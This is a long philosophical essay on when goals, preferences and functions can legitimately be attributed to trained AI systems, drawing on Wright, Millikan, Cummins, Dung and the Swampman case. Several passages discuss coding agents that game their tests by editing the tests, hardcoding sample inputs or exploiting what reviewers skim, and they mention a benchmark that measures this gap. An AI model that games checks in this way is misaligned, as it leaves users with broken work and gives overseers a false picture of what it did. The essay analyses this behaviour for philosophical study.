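# When It Is Legitimate to Attribute Goals or Preferences to a Trained AI System

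## What it means to say that an AI system wants something

People say that a chatbot wants to help, a chess program is after the queen, or a model prefers one answer to another. Philosophers call this attributing goals and preferences, and they were arguing about when it is correct well before today's systems existed. The question matters more now that companies deploy AI systems that work for hours with little supervision, because much of the worry about such systems concerns what they are trying to do. There is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to them, which is the starting point of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an experiment on a language model finding its way across a grid.

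Take an ordinary sentence: "The coding agent wants the tests to pass." A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software, and the tests are small programs that check whether the software works. Someone who says this could mean any of the following:

- The agent's makers built or trained it to pass tests.
- Anyone trying to predict the agent's next move does best by assuming that it is after passing tests.
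- When the agent has a choice, it picks passing tests over other things, such as finishing early or writing tidier code.
- Something inside the agent's network stands for passing tests and steers its behaviour that way.

These claims can be true separately. A company can train an agent to pass tests and end up with one that gives up after two attempts. An agent's behavior can also be easy to predict by assuming it wants to pass tests, even if nothing inside it represents tests and it only has many habits that usually lead to passing them. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines separately what a language model represents internally and how it is disposed to act.

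The word "agent" doesn't help explain what it means for an AI system to want something. Software engineers use it as a technical label for programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act, and argue about intentions and about which mental states cause an action. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) draws this contrast for engineers who might otherwise confuse the two uses.

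It also takes some care to identify which want a system has. "It wants the tests to pass" and "it wants the code to work" usually lead to the same predictions, which differ only where cheating is possible. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues the ways coding agents cheat, including changing the tests and writing code that works only on the sample inputs the tests use. An agent's own words are weak evidence of which want it has. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, lets auditors count a message like "let me just make the test pass" as supporting evidence of intent but never as the main evidence. To catch code written for particular inputs, auditors change an input slightly and check whether the program still works.

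### How a language-model agent is made

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple connected units in which every connection has a numerical weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the "loss", a number that measures how badly the network performs a task. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual stages of training.

Developers first train a network to predict text. The network is trained on writing and computer code, often trillions of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "To be or not to", it should put most of its probability on "be". The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

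Developers then train the base model to act as an assistant, first on example conversations and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it becomes more likely to give answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks, where a system's outputs affect its later inputs and training uses a numerical reward to adjust its behaviour. A coding model, for example, might receive a broken program, edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. When it stops, an automatic checker returns a number, perhaps the share of tests that pass, and training makes the steps that led to high numbers more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained system follows.

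The last stage turns the model into a language-model agent, usually without any training. Someone connects the model to tools for opening files and running commands, writes a prompt that describes the job, and lets the model run for many steps, with the result of each step fed back in.

A working coding agent has at least four candidate goals: producing likely text, giving answers that people rate highly, getting a high score from the checker, and doing what the user asked. The common claim that the agent only predicts text ignores its later training and mistakes the objective that shaped it for a full description of what it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. A model trained only to predict text may also have learned to translate. By the same reasoning, training an agent on tests doesn't show that it wants the tests to pass.

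### Goals and the things people mistake for them

From here on, "goal" means an outcome that a whole system pursues, so that one can judge the system's actions by whether they help bring it about. Five related ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

A function is what a part or an artifact is for, or what it contributes. In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the example of the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, whose function is to gauge temperature. The strip bends when it warms up, but it doesn't pursue a goal. If anything here has a goal, it is the whole thermostat, which Tugby thinks is arguably goal-directed.

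A preference is a ranking of one option over another, whether it shows up in choices or exists as an internal state. A chatbot that always picks the shorter of two poems a user offers it has a preference in at least the first sense, though it may do nothing to bring about short poems.

Training adjusts a network to improve a quantity called the training objective. For an image classifier, a network that labels photographs, the objective is fewer mistakes on a set of labelled pictures. The finished classifier only labels the photographs it is given. It does not look for easier ones, although they would lower its error rate.

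Reward is the number that a system's behaviour earns in reinforcement learning, and it can come apart from what the people who set it up were hoping for. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring the distance. Its visible tests check the features of a program one at a time, for instance four database query commands each on its own. Its held-out tests check the features in combination, as the written specification requires. If *s*_val is the share of visible tests that pass and *s*_test the share of held-out ones, the "reward hacking gap" is

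Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test.

If an agent passes 95 percent of the visible tests but 60 percent of the hidden ones, the gap of 35 percentage points is good evidence that the visible score overstates how well the agent does the real task. It is much weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for a high score, because an agent that was trying to meet the specification but was bad at making features work together would show the same gap.

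Utility is a number attached to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system ranks higher. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows a long tradition in allowing a desire to be a representation of a target state, a ranking of states, or an assignment of utilities to them. Utilities need not have anything to do with reward. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave language models medical records and asked whether each patient should be tested for kidney disease. In some prompts, they stated how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, and *p* is the probability of disease, testing is the better choice when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. These utilities come from the prompt, so another user can reverse them without changing the network's weights.

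### Four senses of "legitimate"

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a want to a machine and when it is useful. For McCarthy, the ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy thought it could be useful even when all of a program's code is available. The program's state at a given moment may be hard to observe, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and an engineer can often find a bug faster by asking what the program wrongly believes than by reading the code.

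People who argue over whether an AI system "really" wants something are often defending different claims, so some further distinctions are useful.

The attribution might be true. Everyone wants that one, and most of the disagreement is over what would make it so.

Saying that an AI system wants something might help predict its behavior, and researchers can measure whether it does. Smolin and Wilder ran this kind of test for belief. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each case, used some of the answers to estimate a single number for how strongly the model believed something, and used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked those answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. This result doesn't establish anything about wanting, but it shows how the predictive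 claim can be tested.

Saying that an AI system wants something might be meant to explain its behavior, which requires more than predicting it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. On List's account, a state such as an intention causes an action when the action would not have happened without that state and would still have happened with it in other, similar circumstances. Citing such a cause can explain, for example, why an agent edited the test rather than the code. List also holds that the success of explanations that cite goals is evidence that the goals are real, just as it is evidence for gravity if scientists can explain how bodies move only by assuming it exists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and held that having goals consists in being well predicted as a goal-seeker.

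Finally, it might be wise to say in public or in law that an AI system wants something. Whether it is wise depends on consequences that the other three senses leave out. Many legal rules, in copyright and criminal law for example, make liability depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that if AI programs lack intentions, such rules might leave nobody liable for harm done through the programs, and they recommend objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may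 not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a judge can apply that rule without deciding whether the system had a goal. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes more generally that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it falls far short of being a moral agent.

Some critics think that attributing goals to AI systems mainly protects the companies and authorities that deploy them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems are tools, because their intentions come from outside and they behave deterministically apart from randomness that developers add on purpose, and that calling them agents draws attention away from those who deploy them. The paper may be right about attention, but its argument against agency is too quick. An employee who carries out a boss's plan is pursuing a goal that someone else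 chose, so the fact that a system's goals come from outside doesn't show that it has none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while its objectives stay grounded in human design and use. If any system fits that description, then something can be a tool and still have a goal.

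### Why consciousness can wait

For people, wanting often comes with a feeling, but most accounts of goals leave the feeling out. They appeal to what a system's history selected it for, how well a goal predicts its behavior, what it chooses, or what its internal states cause, without mentioning experience. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung (2024) gives two reasons for keeping agency and consciousness separate. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so a definition of agency that relied on it would inherit that difficulty. And a separate notion of agency can explain differences between systems that have nothing to do with experience. Dung leaves open whether a being could have every kind of agency in full and feel nothing.

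Not everyone separates wanting from consciousness. *AI Narrative Breakdown* lists "a moment of conscious decision" among the requirements for agency. But Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. If that is right, requiring consciousness means that neither a thermostat nor an AI agent that spends a night repairing software wants anything, and we would still need to describe how the two differ.

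### Seven test cases and five dimensions

Any account of goals should have something sensible to say about each of these:

- A heart. It pumps blood, it plainly has a function, and hardly anyone thinks it wants anything.
- A thermostat, which turns on the heating when the room gets cold. McCarthy was willing to credit even this with beliefs.
- An image classifier, which training shaped for a task but which never acts on its surroundings.
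- A game-playing reinforcement learner, a network that learned a video game from its score. What it does now changes what it sees next.
- A base model, trained to predict text and nothing else.
- A chatbot, which will tell users what it prefers, whether or not its behaviour agrees.
- A coding agent, with access to files and commands and a job to finish.

Dung proposes that agency has five dimensions, that each comes in degrees, and that a system can be high on one and low on another. A yes or no answer for each dimension would leave out much of the information about degree.

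The basic property is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal form of it, as bacteria do, when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, the system works out what each possible action would lead to and how valuable that would be, then picks the best, whereas a system running on habit has learned only which actions tend to have good results. Autonomy is the ability to function without intervention, and it grows as a system relies more on learning and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human carrying out the last step. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. Its minimal form is a learned sensitivity to steps whose benefits come only later, which Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, finds in reinforcement learners. Intentionality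 is acting for reasons, and Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

A system with no goal-directedness scores zero on every other dimension. Dung allows the unqualified claim that one system has more agency than another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

The scheme handles the chatbot and the coding agent well. Dung rates a plain language model low on autonomy, since it does nothing until someone prompts it, and says it lacks efficacy, since it only produces text for a person to act on. With tools, the same network edits files and runs commands by itself. The tools increase its efficacy without changing its weights, so at least one dimension is a property of the model, prompt and tools together.

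Dung's claim about the base model is harder to accept. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, yet says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex base model is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. But the base model doesn't seem to keep seeking anything either. It produces its probabilities and stops, and its training never gave it a chance to steer the text toward passages that are easier to predict. If the attribution is justified because it helps people predict the model's outputs, then saying that the calculator wants the right sum is justified for the same reason. A thermostat seems a better candidate than either, because it acts to restore the temperature when the room cools.

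## Functions that come from a history of selection

A pocket calculator is for doing sums, even if it doesn't want anything, and if it shows 2 + 2 = 5, it is broken. A heart is for pumping blood in much the same way, although nobody designed it. Being useful isn't enough to give something a function. Some astronomers think Jupiter's gravity has often shielded the Earth by pulling in objects that might have hit it. But Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, points out that nobody takes this to be Jupiter's function, except perhaps as a metaphor.

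The most widely accepted explanation of the difference is that hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, whereas Jupiter would exist even if it had never shielded anything. Philosophers call a function that depends on history in this way an etiological function. Trained networks have histories too, so we might be able to use this idea to work out what the parts of a network are for without first deciding whether the network has a mind.

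### Wright's formula and its repair

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a short definition in 1973. The function of X is Z when both of these hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

This definition is much shorter than those of the 1960s, as Godfrey-Smith notes. It separates functions from side effects, because although a heart thumps as well as pumping blood, hearts aren't there because they thump.

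Christopher Boorse soon found a case that fits both conditions and still doesn't look like a function. A gas hose has a leak, and the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin (2022) retells the example in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Yet nobody would say that the leak is for letting out gas, or that it would be malfunctioning if it closed up.

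The word "because" is also a problem. Wright did not want "X is there because it does Z" to mean only that things like X did Z in the past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) objects that Wright never explains how a fact about the present can cause something to be here already. Millikan's own definition is openly historical. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Boorse's leak has no function on this definition, since it isn't a copy of earlier leaks.

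*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends a similar view of biological functions, that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Neander and Millikan disagree about what such a definition is supposed to do. Several critics had objected that William Harvey worked out the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. Neander replies that she is analysing the concept biologists use now. Millikan compares the definition to "water is H₂O", which describes what water is rather than what people have in mind when they ask for it.

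The main advantage of defining function by history is that it explains how a trait can malfunction. A badly diseased heart can't pump. If its function were whatever it does or can do now, pumping wouldn't be its function and nothing would be wrong with it. On the historical view, it is still for pumping because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Garson distinguishes having a function, which depends on a trait's history, from being able to perform it, which depends on the trait's present condition.

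A thing can have a function that most things of its kind fail to perform. Millikan notes that mating displays could still be for attracting mates even if most of them failed. Looking like something with a function isn't enough to have that function, since a piece of driftwood doesn't become an oar by having the right shape.

### From evolution to learning

Millikan's main examples involve copying, but learning can preserve something because of its effects without copying it. Garson describes an infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter cry does, so the piercing cry becomes a habit. The cry isn't copied, but it persists because of its effect, and Garson thinks that gives it a function. The same reasoning applies to brain cells that outlast their neighbours because of what they do.

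Garson therefore defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's "differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population". Nicholas Shea's account, which Butlin adopts, is less unified. It treats natural selection and learning from feedback as separate ways a feature can become stable because of its effects, each of which can create functions. Neither Garson's account nor Shea's gives a function to a leak that persists by poisoning plumbers.

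Butlin then applies the idea to machine learning. Take AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it receives a picture, say of a panda, and gives each category a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and changes the weights so that "panda" would have scored a little higher. After a great many pictures, some pattern of activity inside the network may go with pandas and cause the answer "panda". The comparison with evolution runs like this:

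| | Natural selection | Training an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Traits, among the members of a population | Weights, from one step of training to the next |
| What provides the feedback | The environment, through the number of offspring | The correct labels, through the error |
| What the feedback keeps | Traits that help their bearers to reproduce | Combinations of weights that give right answers |
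| What becomes stable | A trait such as a pumping heart | A pattern that responds to pandas and causes the answer "panda" |

If this is right, the pattern's function is to make the network answer "panda" when there is a panda in the picture. When the pattern responds to a teapot, that is an error, whether or not anyone notices or minds. The pattern keeps this function after training ends, because later events can't change how the weights came about.

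Something can fail to perform its function without being defective. Millikan imagines a mouse called Amos who is disposed to run from cats. Amos won't run from a cat under water, but that doesn't make him defective. The conditions that matter are roughly those in which running away helped earlier mice survive. For a classifier, the equivalent would be the kind of picture it was trained on. If AlexNet labels a chest X-ray "jellyfish", the answer is useless, but the network may not be defective, because it wasn't trained on pictures of that kind.

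### One network is not a population

Garson's definition includes the words "in a population" to rule out cases like rocks scattered on a beach. The soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, so the hard ones are there because they are hard, but their hardness has no function. Garson first argued that these rocks aren't a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Critics then proposed rocks that grind against one another in a tumbler. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as animals do when they share a pool of water. This excludes the rocks in the tumbler because they don't use any resources.

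This makes trouble for the comparison with training. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which changes each weight *w* by the rule

*w*_new = *w*_old − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Gradient descent subtracts η ∂*L*/∂*w* from each weight *w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight rose, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the rate is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. This calculation doesn't compare the network with any rivals. In evolution, a variant has to exist and do well before selection can favour it, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would improve the present network and then makes that change.

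Goldstein and Levinstein think the main difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters, because in both cases an optimization process sets a standard for normal and abnormal performance. They seem right about randomness. A panda detector that developed through small, directed steps still exists because of its effects, since the training program calculates each step from what the network did with a picture. But this doesn't provide the population that Garson's definition requires.

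One could look for a population inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a model that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The model first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method, and later lost the parts that did the memorising. So one way of solving the problem outlasted another within a single network. It isn't clear that the two were using up a common resource in Garson's sense, although the network's limited number of weights is a plausible candidate.

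Millikan argues that a thing can also have a derived function, which comes from the device that produced it. If engineers make a training program to get pictures labelled, and the program does this by producing a network, then the network has the function of labelling pictures, even without ancestors or rivals. Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, makes the same argument about connections between brain cells.

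Training gives networks functions on Shea's and Millikan's accounts, and perhaps on Garson's. But Shea's and Millikan's accounts don't always imply the same functions, and the difference matters most for systems like coding agents.

### What is the frog's detector for?

A frog's visual system has a detector that responds to small, dark, moving things and makes the frog snap at them. Frogs with this detector caught more flies than frogs without it. Is the detector for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things? Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The detector's response was an error if the detector is for finding flies, but if it is for finding small, dark, moving things, it worked correctly and the frog was unlucky.

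The frog's history doesn't obviously settle this, because nearly every successful snap was at something that was both a fly and a small, dark, moving object. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that explain what a mental state is about by its function. Defenders of these theories give different answers. Neander, discussing toads, chooses small, dark, moving objects. Flies are also a plausible answer, because snapping kept the ancestors alive only by getting them food.

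Networks have the same problem. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, then a pattern that responds to cows and a pattern that responds to cows on grass will get the same feedback. When the network misses a cow on a beach, we can't tell from its history whether a cow detector has failed or a cow-on-grass detector has worked. But a developer, unlike a biologist, can go back and search the training data. If a few hundred of the cows were on beaches, and the network lost accuracy whenever it relied on grass, then there is a good case that the pattern is for detecting cows.

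The coding agent's function is less clear than the frog's. Suppose that during training the agent sometimes repaired the program and sometimes changed the test, and the automatic checker accepted both. Training then strengthened both habits because both passed the checker. The frog's ancestors needed real food, but the agent only needed to pass the checker. On Shea's account, the function of these habits seems to be getting a high score from the checker. On Millikan's, the agent also has a derived function of producing working code, because the engineers built the training program for that purpose. When the agent changes a test, it performs the first function but fails at the second.

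Garson allows a single trait to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make us pursue things like food and sex, and through learning it can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. The theory is still consistent, but it means that "what was this system trained to do?" can have two correct answers, and that the answer most people would hope for comes from the engineers' purposes rather than from the feedback.

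### Swampman and the lucky file

The most famous objection to historical theories is a thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules form a perfect duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. If thoughts get their content from functions, his thoughts aren't about anything. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, an informal survey of sympathetic philosophers found that this case did more than anything else to put them off such theories.

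Millikan accepts the conclusion. Swampman's heart has all the marks by which we recognise a purpose but doesn't have one, much as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. Millikan's definition is meant to describe a real phenomenon, as "water is H₂O" does, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it. In the real world, nothing nearly as complicated as a person arises without the right kind of history. Millikan adds that nothing in Swampman could be defective, because no part of him is supposed to do anything.

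In the AI version, a random number generator fills a file with numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained coding agent exactly. This won't happen in practice, because a file of one billion 16-bit weights can be filled in 2^16,000,000,000 ways. If it did, the resulting agent would fix the same bugs as the trained one and cheat on the same tests. But on a historical theory, nothing inside it would have a function, and none of its outputs would be mistakes. A user could still complain that it hadn't done what they asked, but that standard would come from the user.

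This is a good reason not to rely on etiological functions to predict what an agent will do next. The two agents will do the same thing, so whatever lets us predict one must let us predict the other. It is a weaker reason to reject etiological functions altogether, because we may also want to know why a network contains a panda detector. The lucky file differs from the trained one in that respect, since only chance explains its detector.

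The lucky agent might soon acquire functions. Lalor (1998) argues in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that Swampman's states can come to have content if their continued presence has the right kind of cause. Suppose a company tries out the lucky agent, likes the results and copies it onto a thousand servers. The copies exist because the original fixed bugs, which is very close to Millikan's definition of having a function. Ordinary trained models go through the same process whenever a company keeps one version and deletes another.

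Nobody can establish a network's etiological functions by examining its weights alone, because two identical sets of weights could have different histories and therefore different functions. Learning what a part of a network is for, in this sense, requires the training records.

### What next-word training selects for

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" argue that a model trained only to predict text has no connection to the world the text describes. In terms of functions, their argument would be that training selected the model's parts for predicting text, so none of them can have the function of tracking anything else.

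Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. A model predicting the next word of a physics textbook will do better if something inside it tracks the physics.

Natural selection works the same way. It selects only for reproductive success, but the function of hearts is still to pump blood, because that is how they contributed to reproductive success. The "stochastic parrots" argument is therefore another case of the redescription fallacy.

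To show that a particular part has such a function, researchers need evidence that it carries information about something in the world, that the model uses that information, and that this use improved predictions during training. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board. They then trained a separate program to read the board from the model's internal activity, and it identified the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The third condition is inferred, but the inference is reasonable because the legal moves depend on the position, so a model that tracks the position will predict better.

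Later work complicates this by finding that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few simple principles, to get from positions to moves. Each rule could still have its own function, but that function would be much more limited than understanding the game.

Two limits apply even when the evidence is good. First, Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which models represented more about possible futures than they strictly needed to predict the next word. If the extra information never improved a prediction, it is a by-product, like the thump of the heart, and has no function. Second, next-word training favours tracking the world only where the text depends on it. Many people write that bulls hate the colour red, so a model that predicts their sentences well has to track what they believe, whether or not it also tracks what is true about bulls.

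### Having a function without having a goal

Etiological functions set standards for a network's parts and outputs. By these standards, a detector can fail, a label can be wrong, and a prediction can be poor, even if the network doesn't care. Butlin considers such standards necessary for having goals but not sufficient, since they also apply to a heart, which has no goals.

Even the whole AlexNet network is in the same position, since it has the function of labelling pictures but no goal. Accurate text prediction may likewise be just the base model's function, as doing sums is the calculator's, although Dung described it as a goal. Butlin thinks that a system acquires goals only through a more specific kind of learning, in which its outputs affect what happens to it next.

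## Functions that come from present role or from human use

Suppose an engineer opened a file whose numbers match a trained coding agent's by chance. The engineer could still work out which part reads error messages and which part picks the next file to edit. The part that reads error messages seems to have a function in the agent, and it would have the same function if the agent had come into existence this morning.

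Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gives an account of functions that suits this kind of work. Most philosophers at the time assumed that naming a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins thought this was true only of artifacts. The heart's pumping, for example, explains how blood gets around the body but not why animals have hearts.

### Cummins's definition

Take a system *s* that can do something, ψ, and an explanation *A* that accounts for this ability by breaking it down into other abilities. Relative to *A*, the function of a part *x* is to φ when both of these hold:

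- *x* is able to φ in *s*.
- *A* is an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can ψ, and part of what it cites is *x*'s ability to φ there.

This is a systemic function. For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, ψ is carrying food and oxygen around the body, and φ is pumping. Cummins compares it to an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but their function on the line is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product.

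The definition works the same way for a neural network. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside these networks, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) mentions one of its early results, a circuit that detects curves in a large image classifier. Here *s* is the classifier and ψ is labelling pictures correctly. A simple version of *A* might be that early layers respond to short edges, the curve circuit combines edges that bend the same way, later layers combine curves into shapes such as wheels, and the last layer turns shapes into labels. Detecting curves is the circuit's function because the circuit can detect curves and that ability is part of how *A* explains the classifier's labelling.

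A circuit's response to curves isn't enough to establish its function. If the network labelled every picture just as well with the circuit switched off, researchers would have reason to doubt *A*, and therefore the function. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) notes that single units in isolation don't show what they contribute to a network's behaviour, so it also helps to look at several together. We should expect this if a part's function is its role in a larger system.

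Cummins also argued against using history to define functions. Many single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. Some of their marine relatives have one too, although they have no excess water to expel. The vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both, so expelling water can't be the reason. More generally, mutations change an organism's inherited plan regardless of what the new structure will do, and selection only weeds out bad plans afterwards.

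This argument doesn't apply to trained networks, whatever its merits in biology. A curve detector, like the panda detector, exists partly because of its effects, so a trained network's parts can have both etiological and systemic functions.

### Cheap functions and broken parts

The usual complaint about systemic functions is that there are too many of them. Bourgeois argues that Cummins's conditions let nearly any effect count as a function, as long as the system is at least a little complex. For example, Cummins considers whether the heart has the function of making a throbbing noise, since the heartbeat explains why the circulatory system makes one.

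Cummins answers that such an explanation is more worth giving when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's, when they are different in kind, and when the parts must be arranged in a complicated way to produce the system's ability. The noise does badly on all three, since it is just a sound made of smaller sounds. The curve circuit does well, because getting from detecting curves to telling a panda from a teapot takes a lot of organization. Cummins admits that this makes having a function a matter of degree.

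This rules out silly functions but still allows unwelcome ones. Suppose a coding agent can cheat on its tests without a reviewer noticing. This ability is sophisticated, and a good explanation of it might cite one part that recognizes test files and another that estimates which changes the reviewer will skim. Both parts would then have functions that serve cheating.

I don't think Cummins needs to avoid this result, because functions are relative to the ability being explained. A worker on a line that makes two products can have a different function for each. Likewise, a part can have a function in the agent's cheating even if cheating isn't what the agent is for, and a safety team would want to know about that part. But the researcher picks the ability, and we can't use the definition to determine what the whole agent is for. Cummins accepts this about organisms, which have functions only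 as parts of something larger, such as a hive or a corporation.

Malfunction is a harder problem. Suppose a company compresses the classifier to fit on a phone, and the compression ruins the curve circuit. We would like to say the circuit is broken. But Cummins's definition requires that *x* be able to φ, so a circuit that can't detect curves no longer has that function, just as a diseased heart that can't pump blood no longer has the function of pumping it.

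Saying that functions are relative helps less here. We could compare the phone's network with the original, in which the same circuit does detect curves, but we would still need a reason to treat the original as the standard. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function when they explain how bodies work, and that this notion isn't Cummins's.

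De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, attributes the trouble to confusing an explanation of how a thing does something with a demonstration that doing it is what the thing is for. You can play an electric guitar or smash loudspeakers with it. The guitar's structure explains why it is good for both, but doesn't make either one its proper function. Likewise, a complete description of a chatbot's circuits would explain how it does what it does without establishing what it is for. For artifacts, the obvious place to look for a standard of proper function is the people who make and use them.

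### Plates, prototypes and plans

The philosopher Beth Preston accepts both etiological functions, which she calls proper functions, and functions in Cummins's sense, which she calls system functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the example of plates, whose proper function is to hold food. Plates have a system function when someone puts one under a flowerpot or stacks several to press the water out of tofu. A plate malfunctions if it cracks under a hot dinner, but not if it is too light to press tofu, in which case the cook chose the wrong plate.

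Preston doesn't think that intentions determine these functions. People can intend to make plates only because they live among people who already make and use them.

That leaves a problem with brand-new artifacts. No earlier can opener's success could explain why the first one existed. It had a system function if it worked, but if it didn't, it had neither kind of function, even though its inventor would surely have said that it was supposed to open cans. Millikan's derived functions cover this case, because the device gets its function from the intention that produced it, even if it fails.

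Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes turned this into a general challenge to purely historical accounts. They set four requirements for a theory of artifact functions:

- It should separate proper functions from accidental ones.
- It should allow for malfunction.
- It should require some physical support for the claim that a thing has a function.
- It should give the right functions to brand-new artifacts.

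Purely historical accounts, they argued, can't meet the last of these. Their alternative starts from how people use things. In Vermaas and Houkes (2003), *Developing Plans of Use*, designers begin with users' goals and work out a plan, a series of actions by which users can reach them. The plan for an electric kettle is roughly to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Their theory of function is known as the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution. On this theory, someone can ascribe the function of boiling water to the kettle under three conditions:

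- *Intention.* The person believes that the kettle can boil water when someone follows the plan, and that this helps the plan to succeed.
- *Causal role.* The person can justify these beliefs, for instance by knowing how the heating element works.
- *Evolution.* Whoever devised the plan chose the kettle for its ability to boil water and passed the plan on to others.

The theory covers new inventions, because a plan for using a kettle can exist before any kettle has boiled water. But on this theory, a designer's intention alone doesn't give an object a function. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result doesn't have the function of space travel, because nobody could justify the belief that it would fly.

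Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replies that theories based on intentions, including this one, fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones. For example, if I devise a sound plan for pressing tofu with plates and tell my friends about it, I seem to have met all three conditions, but pressing tofu still doesn't seem like something plates are for. Preston suspects that no theory can meet all four requirements, and would give up the one about new artifacts to preserve the social side of artifact functions.

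Things that have never worked are also a problem for accounts that base function on past success. People have made fertility talismans for centuries, and the talismans seem to be for fertility, even though none of them exists because an earlier one worked. An AI product that its makers sell for detecting lies from facial expressions, and that can't do it, would raise the same problem. I would say that the product is for detecting lies but fails at it, so what people sell a thing for must have some bearing on its function.

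Being new is less of a problem for neural networks than for can openers, because training gives a network a history before anyone uses it. The harder cases are trained networks that people put to a new use.

### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett has a well-known example about new uses, in which American engineers build a drinks machine with a detector for US quarters. When a quarter drops in, the detector goes into a certain state and the machine accepts the coin. If the detector goes into that state for a worthless metal slug, it has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight as US quarters. Dennett asks whether the detector makes a mistake each time it goes into that state for a quarter-balboa.

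Dennett thought that a US quarter detector that has been moved to Panama makes no mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa, provided that someone has picked the machine for that job. The detector's internals haven't changed, so they can't settle whether its state means "US quarter" or "quarter-balboa".

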